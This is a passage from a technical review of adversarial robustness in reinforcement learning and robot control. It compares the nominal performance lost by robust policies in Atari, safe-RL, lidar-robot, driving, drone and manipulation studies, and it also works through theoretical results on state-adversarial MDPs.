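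These ceilings can hide differences that the game doesn't score, but not lost points. Pong scores can also fall when training goes badly. A policy trained with half its frames under attack scored 10.1, and it still lost every point when attacked. The size of the adversary's budget probably explains the small losses better. The adversary could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range, a single step of brightness, which can fool a fragile network but doesn't make a ball on the left look like a ball on the right. As with the bridge and a 0.3 m offset, the best action is the same in every possible state, so the policy has no reason to be cautious. We can infer little from Atari results at this budget about what happens when errors hide information that the policy needs.

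### Reward and safety, measured separately

Most benchmarks use one number to measure both speed and safety. Safe reinforcement learning separates them by having the policy maximise reward while keeping the total cost of constraint violations below a limit. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested this setting with a simulated car, drone and ant. In the Run task, the robot earns reward for speed but incurs a cost if it exceeds a speed limit or leaves its lane. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that lies partly outside the permitted area.

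One of the attacks chooses false readings that *raise* the robot's reward. Any policy that earns more than the best safe policy must be unsafe, because otherwise it would itself be the best safe policy. An attack that raises the reward can therefore push the robot over the safety limit, and nobody watching the reward would notice a problem.

Liu and colleagues trained policies on readings perturbed by this attack. The table compares these policies with standard safe policies and lists the highest cost across three attacks.

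| Task | Standard reward | Robust reward | Nominal loss | Standard cost under attack | Robust cost under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car-Run | 561 | 498 | 11% | 184 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 226 | 35% | 79 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 596 | 15% | 121 | 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 275 | 39% | 89 | 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 358 | 49% | 29 | 6.8 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 123 | 34% | 81 | 5.7 |

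Robust policies lose substantial nominal return in every task, apparently because they keep a safety margin. In Car-Run, the reward-raising attack increased the standard policy's reward from 561 to 625 and its cost from almost zero to 184. The same attack increased the robust policy's reward from 498 to 552, still below what the standard policy earned without an attack, and its cost stayed near zero. This is what we would expect if the robust policy normally keeps the car far enough below the speed limit that the worst false readings bring it only close to the limit.

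The smoothness penalty did much worse. On Car-Circle it lost only 2% of the reward, but its cost under attack reached 126, compared with 89 for the standard policy. A policy that earns the most reward the cost limit allows operates right at that limit, and making it respond smoothly to errors doesn't necessarily move it further from the limit.

Some training runs produced policies that avoided violations but earned almost no reward. Liu and colleagues also tried the smoothness penalty with their own attacks supplying the false readings. On Ant-Circle, these policies violated no constraint under any of the three attacks, but they earned less than 1 point of reward, against 187 for the standard policy. Judged only by constraint violations, they would rank as the safest policies in the study. Liu and colleagues count any policy that earns less than 30% of the standard reward as a failure and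 exclude it from the ranking.

### Changes the adversary was never allowed to make

Nominal return also doesn't measure how a policy performs when observations change slightly in ways the budget doesn't cover. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, blurred, rotated and shifted the images in Atari games, changed their brightness and contrast, and added compression artefacts. These changes used no knowledge of the policy, but they were enough to make standard policies fail. Rotating the BankHeist image by 1.4 degrees reduced the score to 2, and shifting the Pong image by two pixels along one axis and one along the other made the policy lose every point.

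Korkmaz then tested policies trained with the state-adversarial method of Zhang and colleagues and found them *more* vulnerable than standard policies to several of these changes. The robust objective doesn't rule this out, because a one-degree rotation moves edges across pixels and changes some of them by much more than 1/255, producing images far outside the set the policy trained on. If a camera on a real machine sits at a slight angle, the robust policy could lose more return than its nominal score suggests, even with no attacker present. This finding about images may not carry over to robots like Hopper that receive a short list of joint angles and speeds.

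### Runs, weights and budgets

The same method can score very differently from one study to the next. Three recent studies tested WocaR on Walker2d at a budget of 0.05. Li and colleagues reported a nominal return of 4,226 and a worst-case return of 1,064, Nakanishi and colleagues reported 4,579 and 3,791, and Andam and colleagues reported 6,403 and 185. The studies used different sets of attacks, and Andam and colleagues also rewrote the code, so it's unclear from these figures which difference mattered.

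Andam and colleagues found an error in the original code for the smoothness penalty, and later projects copied that error. It affects the search for the reading that changes the action most. Early in training, the faulty search stays very close to the true state, so the penalty is weaker than it should be. Policies trained with this search may have kept more nominal return than they would have if the method had been implemented as described.

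The figure after a "±" usually gives the spread between episodes of one chosen policy, so it is a poor guide to how another training run would turn out. The reported nominal return also depends on how the policy was chosen. For DDPG, Zhang and colleagues trained 11 policies per method and reported the one with the median return *under attack*, whose nominal return could be well above or below the median nominal return of the 11.

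Researchers also tune the weight of the robustness penalty. Zhang and colleagues tried six values for SA-PPO, from 0.003 to 1. At zero, SA-PPO would be ordinary PPO and lose no nominal return. Andam and colleagues searched over weights and learning rates, and discarded candidates with poor nominal returns before testing the rest against attacks. This is a sensible way to find a usable policy, but it removes the most conservative candidates before anyone measures how conservative the method is. Plain worst-case training has no such weight, so its 57% average loss in the study by Li and colleagues comes from one fixed objective, while SA-PPO's small losses come from a weight the researchers chose.

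The three recent studies all use budgets of 0.05 for Walker2d, 0.075 for Hopper and 0.15 for HalfCheetah, which they took from earlier papers rather than from the errors of real sensors. Because the budgets differ, the tasks are hard to compare. Plain worst-case training lost the most return on HalfCheetah and Ant, which have the largest budgets, so either the tasks or the budgets could be responsible. Training the same robot at several budgets would help separate the two.

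Even a reliably measured loss of return doesn't show how the policy behaves. On HalfCheetah, where stumbling doesn't end an episode, the plain worst-case policy scored 1,412 with a spread of only 99 between episodes, which suggests a slow, steady gait. RADIAL scored 2,531 on Walker2d with a spread of 1,089. A fall ends the episode there, so the robot may have walked well in some episodes and fallen early in others. On Hopper, the plain worst-case policy scored 2,101 with correct readings and 3,156 under one of the Q-function attacks, even though the attack was meant to lower its score. The policy was evidently making poor use of correct readings. It may have been too cautious and the false readings happened to speed it up, or it may just have been bad at hopping. Finding out which would require a record of its speed and falls as well as its return.

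## Does the loss appear on robots and in driving?

Tests on robots and in driving simulators record whether the machine finished its task, how fast it went and whether it crashed, which a single return figure doesn't show. The best-known physical test, reported by Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, found a heavy loss. It used a four-wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. The person switches the robot on and off with hand gestures, which one neural network recognises in camera images. Once the robot is on, a second network takes 541 distance readings from a lidar, a laser rangefinder, and picks one of seven actions: stay, or go forward or backward, either straight, to the left or to the right.

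Both networks learned from demonstrations (1,825 labelled images and 2,705 labelled lidar scans) rather than from reward, so there is no return to compare. The loss has to be judged by how well the robot did its job when not under attack.

### The robot that had to stop for obstacles

For the lidar network, the researchers didn't use small perturbations. They defined sets of scans in which something is right in front of the robot, and required the network never to choose a forward action for any scan in those sets. Training minimises

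$$E(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}W_j(\theta),\qquad W_j(\theta)=\max_{x\in D_j}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x),z_j\big)$$

The first term, $E(\theta)$, is the ordinary error of the network $f_\theta$, averaged over the training examples. $W_j(\theta)$ is the network's worst error in $D_j$, one of the $k$ restricted regions. The desired output in that region is $z_j$, and $\ell$ measures how far the network's output for a single scan is from $z_j$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the worst errors count. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case that drops the first term and makes each region a small ball around a training example. The researchers computed an upper bound on the worst error in each region, which guaranteed that the finished network would not drive forward there.

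They tried three levels of strictness. At level 1, the rule applied when three neighbouring laser rays measured 20 cm or less. At level 2, one such ray was enough. Level 3 also covered scans in which the other rays reached up to 4 m instead of 3 m.

| | Standard | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenarios completed | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Accuracy on training scans | 98.8% | 99.7% | 97.1% | 57.3% |
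| Accuracy on held-out scans | 84.7% | 76.8% | 73.4% | 53.2% |

The level 1 network failed to get around some boxes and along a narrow hallway. The level 2 network failed at both of these and at a gate. The guarantee was still useful, because an attack could make the standard network drive forward with a large object 10 cm in front of it. Level 3 looks like a different kind of failure. That network had never learned the task, since it got 43% of its own training scans wrong.

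### Transient, systematic and conditional errors

Lechner and colleagues sort a controller's errors by where they occur. A *transient* error is a large error at one input when the controller handles all nearby inputs well, such as a single misread camera frame. A *systematic* error is a large error on every input, as when a robot always steers too far left. A *conditional* error is a large average error in one region of inputs and a small one elsewhere. Transient and systematic errors are extreme cases of conditional errors, where the region is a single input or all inputs.

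They argue that training with restricted regions tends to produce conditional errors just outside those regions. Training continues until the worst error inside the regions is below a threshold $\delta$. If the network's overall training error is at least $\delta$, and new data are no easier than the training data, then the average error outside the regions is at least $\delta$. This part of the argument is not very informative, because one of its premises is that the network's error on the ordinary data is at least $\delta$.

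The second part is about where the damage occurs. If distant examples don't affect each other, and retraining a network doesn't otherwise change its performance, then adding a restricted region can't affect an example far from it, so any example that gets worse must be near a boundary.

Errors of this kind resemble excessive caution. The robot must not drive forward when a box is 15 cm ahead, but driving forward may be correct when the box is at 25 cm. The two scans are nearly the same, so a network that has to rule out driving forward at 15 cm will easily rule it out at 25 cm too. The warehouse robot that treats the shelving as nearer than it is makes the same mistake. In the experiment, the level 1 and level 2 networks failed only while the robot was moving forward, which fits this account. But the researchers graded each scenario only as a pass or a fail, so the results don't distinguish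 a robot that stopped from one that turned the wrong way.

The gesture network was trained with the more familiar kind of robust training, which allowed each pixel to change by up to 0, 1 or 2 brightness steps out of 255. Over seven scenarios, the three versions made 2, 2 and 18 errors, respectively, that switched the robot on or off without a command. Their accuracy on unperturbed validation images was 98.4%, 92.8% and 71.9%. The first drop in accuracy, of more than five points, made no visible difference to the robot, but the second made the robot close to unusable. The 18 errors were spread over all seven scenarios, and the researchers class them as transient.

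These errors were not cautious. Four of them happened in a scenario where the robot had to stay idle, so the robot must have switched itself on, since that is the only mode change it can make when off. Poor perception can make a robust robot act recklessly as well as too cautiously.

### Crashes in a driving simulator

The obvious objection was that the 2021 networks were too small or used outdated training methods. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 435 networks to test this objection, trying larger networks, smoother activation functions, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

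In the driving task, a network predicts the curvature of the road ahead from a camera image. It learned from recordings of a human driver on a test track in summer and winter. The researchers then tested its steering in VISTA, a simulator built from real driving data, and counted a crash whenever the car left the road. Each network drove 100 runs in each of four conditions, two of which, autumn and night, were missing from its training data. The table gives crashes per 100 runs for the baseline convolutional network and the vision transformer.

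| | Budget 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summer, convolutional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Summer, transformer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Winter, convolutional | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 | 51 |
| Winter, transformer | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Autumn, convolutional | 1 | 30 | 40 | 61 | 85 |
| Autumn, transformer | 0 | 43 | 65 | 74 | 78 |
| Night, convolutional | 36 | 78 | 78 | 93 | 87 |
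| Night, transformer | 68 | 69 | 80 | 81 | 64 |

In summer and winter, small budgets caused almost no loss, and the transformer performed well even at a budget of 8. The loss appeared in autumn, when each of the five network designs had 0 to 7 crashes after standard training and 14 to 45 after robust training with the smallest budget. A developer who tested only in familiar weather would have missed this. The night results are harder to interpret because the standard networks already crashed in 36 to 71 runs.

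The network controlled only the steering, so it couldn't respond to uncertainty by slowing down, and its errors put the car off the road. These runs also had no attacker, so they measure how much robust training worsens closed-loop driving but not how much it helps under attack. Both measurements are needed to judge whether the tradeoff is bad overall.

The follow-up also returned to the lidar task, where making the level 1 network about 16 times larger raised its accuracy from 75.1% to 78.7%. This is still below the 80% that the researchers consider necessary for acceptable behaviour on the physical robot. The standard networks of this design scored between 83% and 85%.

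### An exception in the gesture task

For the gesture task, the researchers collected 459 new images at a different time and place from the training data. On these images, the largest vision transformer reached 85.9% accuracy with standard training, 89.9% with adversarial training at a budget of 1, and 89.6% at a budget of 2.

A robust network beat its standard counterpart on new, unperturbed images, but the improvement is about as large as the variation between training runs, so it may partly be luck. When an attacker could change each pixel by 4 steps, the robust transformer, trained at budget 2, got 92% of the validation images right, compared with 44% for the standard one.

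The result also depends on the choice of baseline, as the HalfCheetah losses did. The best standard model was the smallest transformer, at 94.1%, and the robust networks score four to five points lower. Robust training improves the large transformer for someone who has already settled on it, but anyone free to choose another network gives up some accuracy for robustness.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

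*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts reinforcement learning with imitation, in which a policy learns from actions labelled by an expert. The difference matters here because a network that learns from demonstrations is never trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. If the car drifts toward the edge of the road, the network may receive images unlike any in the human driver's recordings and then make a larger mistake.

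*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical result that errors can accumulate with the square of the task's length when a policy learns from a fixed dataset, but only in proportion to its length when the policy can interact with the world during training. With a fixed dataset, doubling the length of a drive could then quadruple the accumulated error rather than double it. The crash counts from VISTA are therefore a poor estimate of what a reward-trained driver would lose. During training, such a driver would also have been penalised for leaving the road, and could have learned to slow down if it controlled its speed.

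The autumn result carries over best, because Korkmaz similarly found that robust training made reward-trained Atari policies more vulnerable to some image changes outside the budget. The difficulty of fitting the data should carry over too, at least to policies that use cameras. A network that must give nearly the same answer for every image in a ball around each example has a harder function to learn, whether it learns the answers from a human or from reward. This matters less for a policy that receives a short list of speeds and distances.

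Errors could plausibly cluster near restricted regions in reinforcement learning, but the demonstration results don't establish this. In imitation learning, every wrong label counts as an error even when the action is harmless, whereas a policy trained on reward can give up accuracy where mistakes reduce the reward very little.

### Reward-trained cars at a junction

Two studies by largely the same researchers test reward-trained driving directly. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) both use an unprotected left turn in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The policy observes the car's speed and heading and the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles, and it controls only the car's acceleration. A run succeeds if the car reaches the target lane without a collision.

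The 2025 study introduced a robust method called IGCARL, and the 2026 study introduced another called CARRL. Both studies also included standard PPO and an older robust method, DARRL.

| | Success, no attack | Average speed, no attack | Success under attack, ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, 2025 tests | 100% | 13.05 m/s | 1% |
| IGCARL, 2025 tests | 100% | 12.57 m/s | 87% |
| DARRL, 2025 tests | 98.5% | 12.78 m/s | 68% |
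| PPO, 2026 tests | 100% | 12.97 m/s | 13% |
| CARRL, 2026 tests | 100% | 10.98 m/s | 96% |
| DARRL, 2026 tests | 82% | 12.73 m/s | 42% |

IGCARL and CARRL completed every turn when the readings were correct, but they were slower than PPO, IGCARL by about 4% and CARRL by 15%. At these speeds, CARRL takes 9.1 seconds to travel 100 m and PPO takes 7.7. Wei and colleagues describe the lower speed as a trade-off toward more cautious driving, and CARRL is the clearest case in this group of a working policy that gives up speed for robustness. These results don't show that the extra slowness made CARRL more robust than IGCARL, because the two studies used different attackers, and the 2026 attacker could interfere only a limited number of times per run.

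Most of this slowdown might not have shown up in the return. In the 2026 study, the car's reward at each step is its speed divided by the maximum speed, minus 1 for a collision. A slower car gets less reward per step but needs more steps to cover the same distance. If a run ends when the car completes the turn, these effects cancel apart from discounting, and a 15% loss of speed produces a much smaller loss of return.

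DARRL had the opposite problem, crashing in 18% of runs without an attack in the 2026 tests. Wei and colleagues say that policies trained under constant attack became too aggressive because they saw too little normal driving to learn what it looks like. If so, the aggression must have been in when DARRL entered the junction, since its average speed was slightly below that of PPO, which never crashed. DARRL crashed in only 1.5% of runs in the 2025 tests of the same manoeuvre, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

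CARRL may also hesitate under attack. The researchers trained a version of CARRL against an adversary that could interfere at every step, then compared it with ordinary CARRL under the same constant attack. Ordinary CARRL had fewer collisions but a slightly lower success rate, so more of its runs must have ended with the car neither crashing nor arriving, as would happen if it waited too long at the junction. Failing to arrive is clearly better for a passenger than crashing, but the success rate counts both the same way.

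### Drones that run out of time

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) studies a simulated drone that has to reach a destination while avoiding other aircraft. The attacker sends false satellite signals, which shift the drone's estimate of its position. A mission fails if the drone doesn't arrive within 500 steps.

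With a constant position offset, the standard policy did better than several robust ones. The best of the older robust methods completed 20% to 24% of missions, and some completed almost none. The study's own method, which exposes a robust policy to gradually stronger observation perturbations, completed 99% to 100%. The policies failed by not reaching their destination rather than by colliding, so counting only crashes would have made the older methods look much better than they were.

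When the attacker instead shifted the drone's apparent position away from nearby obstacles, most policies still reached the goal. The new method's median flight took up to about 22% fewer steps than the best robust competitor's, so robust policies that reach the goal can still differ a lot in how directly they fly.

All these flights were under attack, so they don't measure a nominal loss. The closest evidence comes from training the initial policies, which resist an adversary's interference with their *actions*. A parameter $\alpha$ set the strength of this robustness. As $\alpha$ rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward at the end of training fell and became more variable. This is consistent with a trade-off, but the adversary takes part in this training, so some of the fall may just reflect a harder task.

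### Legged robots

Evidence on walking robots has the same gap. In *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025), a two-legged robot with adversarial training stayed up for an average of 9.71 seconds under disturbances to its torso, 14% longer than with the same joint model but no adversarial training. These disturbances changed the robot's motion rather than its sensor readings, so the result concerns a different kind of robustness.

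*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with false observations on two four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. Their performance dropped when defensive training began and then gradually recovered. Because this recovery took place under attack, it shows that the policies learned to cope with the attack, but not whether the robots walk as fast as before when their sensors are accurate.

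### Robot arms that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models show the smallest losses. These large networks take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They lose much less than the 2021 robot, although both learn mainly from demonstrations. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tested one called OpenVLA-OFT on two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, Goal and Long. The attacker places a patch with an adversarial pattern in the camera's view, and the defence fine-tunes the part of the network that processes images.

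| | Goal, standard | Goal, robust | Long, standard | Long, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 97.2% | 96.4% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| Patches in both cameras | 22.2% | 96.2% | 10.0% | 85.2% |
| Patches redesigned for the policy under test | 22.2% | 85.4% | 10.0% | 43.8% |

Each figure comes from 500 attempts, so the differences without an attack are four and three failures, well within chance. On an older model, OpenVLA, the same defence lowered success on the Goal tasks from 79.2% to 77.2%, also a small drop.

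One reason may be large-scale pre-training. The 2022 follow-up had already named large pre-trained, attention-based models as a promising direction. The attack also differs in that a patch covers part of the image and leaves the rest readable, so the correct movement usually stays the same and caution is unnecessary. The protection is correspondingly narrow. On OpenVLA, success under the patch attack rose from 0% to 60.4%, but it reached only 2.8% under another attack designed to disrupt the model's attention. Success rates also don't record time, so an arm that paused before every grasp would score the same as long as it finished.

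The researchers also reused the defence by taking the changes that fine-tuning had made to networks for other tasks and adding them to a network with no adversarial training. Adding the changes from a single source lowered unattacked success on Goal from 97.2% to about 93%. Combining two sources and rescaling the result kept it at 97.2%, so most of that loss came from how they transferred the defence. On PiPER, a physical robot arm, this kind of transfer raised average success under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%.

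Guo and colleagues also report gains on a physical robot. On an FR5 arm under four types of perturbation, their robust model's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than that of the standard model $\pi_0$ when both learned from 25 demonstrations, and 30 points higher when they learned from 100. Robust training may therefore help partly by making up for scarce data, in which case the benefit will shrink as datasets grow.

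### The missing physical test

The wheeled robot and both arms ran policies learned from demonstrations, while the driving and drone results for reward-trained policies come from simulators. The main figures for the arms are success rates under perturbation, which measure the benefit of robustness but not the loss in nominal return. The most useful missing experiment would run a standard and a robust reward-trained policy on the same physical machine, without an attacker, and record speed, time to goal and how often it fails to move.

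The result is hard to predict because real sensors are noisy even without an attack. In simulation, random noise alone removed much of the standard SAC policy's return on HalfCheetah. If a physical robot's ordinary sensor noise had a similar effect, the standard policy could never run at full speed, and much of the nominal loss measured in simulation would disappear. The 2021 robot is a reason not to count on this, since it also had real sensors and the standard lidar network was the only one that completed every scenario.

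## Is some loss unavoidable in theory?

Experiments can only compare the policies that training produced. To learn whether a better robust policy exists, researchers study problems simple enough to solve exactly. They ask whether a single policy has the highest worst-case return from every state and, separately, whether maximizing worst-case return necessarily lowers nominal return. Such a policy can exist and still lose a lot of nominal return, as in the example of the detour around the ravine.

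### A task with no best robust policy

Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020 that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best from every state. Their counterexample is the three-state task in which the coin-flipping policy earned 50. In each state, the robot can stay or move to the next state in the cycle S1, S2, S3, S1. It earns 1 each time it moves out of S1 or stays in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The adversary can report any state as any other. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100.

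The table gives worst-case returns. The first four rows come from the 2020 paper, and the last follows from the same equations.

| Policy | From S1 | From S2 | From S3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary optimum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay 90% of the time | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

The ordinary optimum moves in S1 and stays elsewhere, so the adversary can make it do the opposite in every state. Six of the eight deterministic policies stay after some reports and move after others, and the adversary can defeat them all the same way. The other two ignore the reports, and the coin flip beats each of them from at least one state. By contrast, an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any random one.

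A policy can match "always stay" from S2 and S3 only if it stays after every report, because the adversary can report S2 as anything. But such a policy earns nothing from S1, because it never leaves. Other policies earn something from S1, so no policy is best from all three states.

The problem arises because the policy must choose one action for several possible states. It is less severe when the policy observes the true state and only the dynamics are uncertain. In that case, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a single policy can be optimal from every individual starting state, but this result fails if the starting state can be random.

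Sun and Zheng treat the robust problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy commits first and the adversary responds. To compute values, they repeatedly update the policy, the adversary's response and the estimated returns. They note that these estimates may never converge, because a policy at which they would converge may not exist.

### Fixing where episodes start

The difficulty disappears if the designer says how much each starting state matters. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, weight each state's worst-case value by the probability of starting there:

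$$\max_\pi \sum_{s_0}\Pr(s_0)\,\min_\nu V^{\pi\circ\nu}(s_0)$$

They prove that some policy attains this maximum whenever the numbers of states and actions are finite. A policy is then a finite table of probabilities. The set of such tables is closed and bounded, and the objective changes continuously with the entries, so it reaches its maximum. The theorem covers teams of agents that each face their own adversary, including a team of one, such as a single robot. It does not cover continuous tasks such as Hopper.

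The best policy now depends on where episodes start, unlike in an ordinary MDP. If every episode of the three-state task starts in S2, "always stay" earns 100, with no nominal loss. If all three starts are equally likely, "always stay" is still the best memoryless policy, but it averages 66.7, a nominal loss of 33%. If every episode starts in S1, the best memoryless policy stays about 90% of the time and earns 60.7, a loss of 39%.

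A robot can avoid that last loss with simple memory. If it knows it starts in S1 and can count its steps, it can move once, then stay forever, and earn 100 under every attack. But memory doesn't restore a policy that is best from every state, because the right first action in S1 is wrong in S2, and the adversary can make the first report identical in both.

The 2020 theorem shows that "the best robust policy" may be undefined until someone specifies the starting distribution. It doesn't by itself show that robustness reduces nominal return. Once that distribution is specified, the loss in this one small task can range from zero to 39%, depending on where the robot starts and what it can remember.

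### A one-step example

A one-decision problem shows how the lost nominal return grows with the adversary's budget $\varepsilon$. A controller has to match a number $x$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. It observes $y = x + \delta$, where an adversary that knows $x$ chooses $\delta$ with $|\delta| \le \varepsilon$. The controller outputs $u = ky$, and its squared error is $(u-x)^2$. The gain $k$ sets how heavily the controller relies on the reading, from ignoring it at $k=0$ to copying it at $k=1$. When the readings are correct, the mean squared error is $(1-k)^2$, so the nominal optimum is $k=1$, where the error is zero.

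The error is $u - x = (k-1)x + k\delta$. For $k$ between 0 and 1, the adversary does most damage by making both terms point the same way, so the size of the error is $(1-k)|x| + k\varepsilon$. Squaring this and averaging over $x$ gives the expected worst-case cost,

$$J(k) = (1-k)^2 + 2\varepsilon m\,k(1-k) + \varepsilon^2k^2,\qquad m = \sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$$

where $m$ is the average size of $x$. Gains outside this range do worse. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best gain,

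$$k^* = \frac{1-\varepsilon m}{1-2\varepsilon m+\varepsilon^2}$$

with any result above 1 replaced by 1 and any below 0 replaced by 0.

| Budget ε | Best gain | Nominal cost | Worst-case cost | Worst-case cost if k stays at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.69 |

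When $\varepsilon$ is below $m$, the robust controller gives up no nominal return. Lowering the gain slightly from 1 shrinks the adversary's contribution to the error in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but adds a new error in proportion to $|x|$. This helps only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $m$, the average size of $x$. When $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1/m$, about 1.25, the reading is so unreliable that the controller does best to ignore it and always output zero.

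Between these two budgets, the controller gives up a lot of nominal performance for little protection. At $\varepsilon = 1$, halving the gain raises the nominal cost from 0 to 0.25 but lowers the worst-case cost only from 1.00 to 0.90. The halved gain has the lower average cost only if the adversary is present in more than about 71% of cases.

The exact thresholds depend on the controller having a constant gain and the sensor being perfect when nobody attacks it. Suppose the reading also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, which the adversary can see before it acts. Without an attack, the best gain is now 0.8 and the average cost is 0.20. An adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, which caused no loss with the perfect sensor, lowers the best gain to about 0.61 and raises the nominal cost to 0.245, an increase of 23%.

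With noise, every budget above zero causes some loss. The nominal optimum is a compromise between trusting the sensor too much and too little, so a small change in gain barely lowers the nominal return. Even a weak adversary therefore makes a small reduction in gain worthwhile. In the noiseless problem, even a small reduction lowered the return appreciably, and a weak adversary wasn't enough to make it worthwhile. This matters for robots because their sensors always have some noise.

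### When the ordinary optimum is already robust

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reach the opposite conclusion in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*. They proved an early version of the theorem that applied to the bridge with a 0.3 m offset. In their version, if no allowed perturbation changes the best action, which they call the consistency assumption of policy, then the ordinary optimal policy is also the best one under attack, from every state.

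To state it, let $Q^*$ be the action-value function of the ordinary optimal policy. The part of $B(s)$ that leaves the best action alone is

$$B^*(s) = \{\hat{s}\in B(s) : \arg\max_a Q^*(\hat{s},a) = \arg\max_a Q^*(s,a)\}$$

and the assumption is that $B^*(s) = B(s)$ for every state $s$. The result is then almost immediate. A false report never changes what the policy does, or at most swaps one optimal action for another, so the policy earns its ordinary value under every attack. No policy can have a higher value than that, with or without an adversary.

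Li and colleagues reach the result through an operator that updates estimated returns:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s')}Q\big(s',\,\arg\max_{a'}Q(\hat{s},a')\big)\Big]$$

At the next state $s'$, the robot takes the action that looks best from the false reading $\hat{s}$, and the adversary chooses $\hat{s}$ so that this action is as bad as possible in $s'$. Under the consistency assumption, the minimum over $\hat{s}$ has no effect, so the equation becomes the ordinary one for an optimal policy, which $Q^*$ solves. Without the assumption, repeated updates need not converge, the same problem Sun and Zheng ran into.

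The proof is sound, but its assumption, taken literally, almost never holds. Suppose the warehouse robot's position can vary continuously and its sensor may be wrong by up to 10 cm. The assumption then requires any two positions within 10 cm of each other to share a best action. Because a chain of such positions connects one end of the aisle to the other, every position in the aisle must have the same best action, and the robot doesn't need its sensor. The same argument applies to any connected state space, however small the budget.

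The assumption can hold without being trivial if the possible states are well separated from one another. Atari games come close to this. Sun and Zheng observe that adding bounded noise to every pixel mostly produces images the game could never show, so an altered frame is seldom a genuine frame that calls for a different move.

Li and colleagues argue that in continuous spaces the exceptions are too few to matter. They prove that every exceptional state lies within $\varepsilon$ of either a state where two or more actions tie for best or a point in a set of zero volume where $Q^*$ jumps. From this they estimate that the total volume of the exceptional states is of order $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of state coordinates. This volume is negligible when $\varepsilon$ is small and $d$ is large.

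The estimate applies to ties at isolated points, but ties usually occur along boundaries. If "steer left" is best on one side of a room and "steer right" on the other, the two actions tie, or $Q^*$ jumps, along a line between the two sides. In a room 10 m square with a 10 cm sensor error, the exceptional states form a strip 20 cm wide that covers 2% of the floor. The strip's area shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, not $\varepsilon^2$. Adding speed, heading and other coordinates to the state doesn't reduce the fraction if the boundary still depends on position alone.

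Volume is also the wrong measure because a robot may pass through a tiny region on every trip, as it does on the bridge. Good control can increase the time a robot spends in such a region. If a robot that can only steer left or right has to follow the centre line of an aisle, the better it follows the line, the more of its time it spends within 10 cm of it, where a false reading can reverse its choice.

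The conclusion has a better defence that doesn't need the assumption. Near a tie, the wrong action is nearly as good as the right one. If $Q^*(s,a)$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, acting on a reading that is wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ loses at most $2L\varepsilon$ in value per decision. Over a whole episode, the ordinary optimal policy therefore loses at most $2L\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ under attack, and its worst-case return is within that amount of the best any policy could achieve. The robot on the centre line may waver, but it loses little return if a few centimetres hardly change the value of its actions.

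This argument fails where values change abruptly, such as at the edge of a bridge or in front of an obstacle, and those states are the reason people want a robust policy.

Consistency is sufficient for a policy to be robust without loss, but not necessary. In the one-step example, the best action is $u = x$, which differs for every $x$, so consistency fails everywhere. Copying the reading was still the best constant gain in both the nominal and the worst case whenever $\varepsilon$ was below 0.80. The attack raised the cost from 0 to $\varepsilon^2$, but a more cautious constant gain would not have reduced the worst-case cost.

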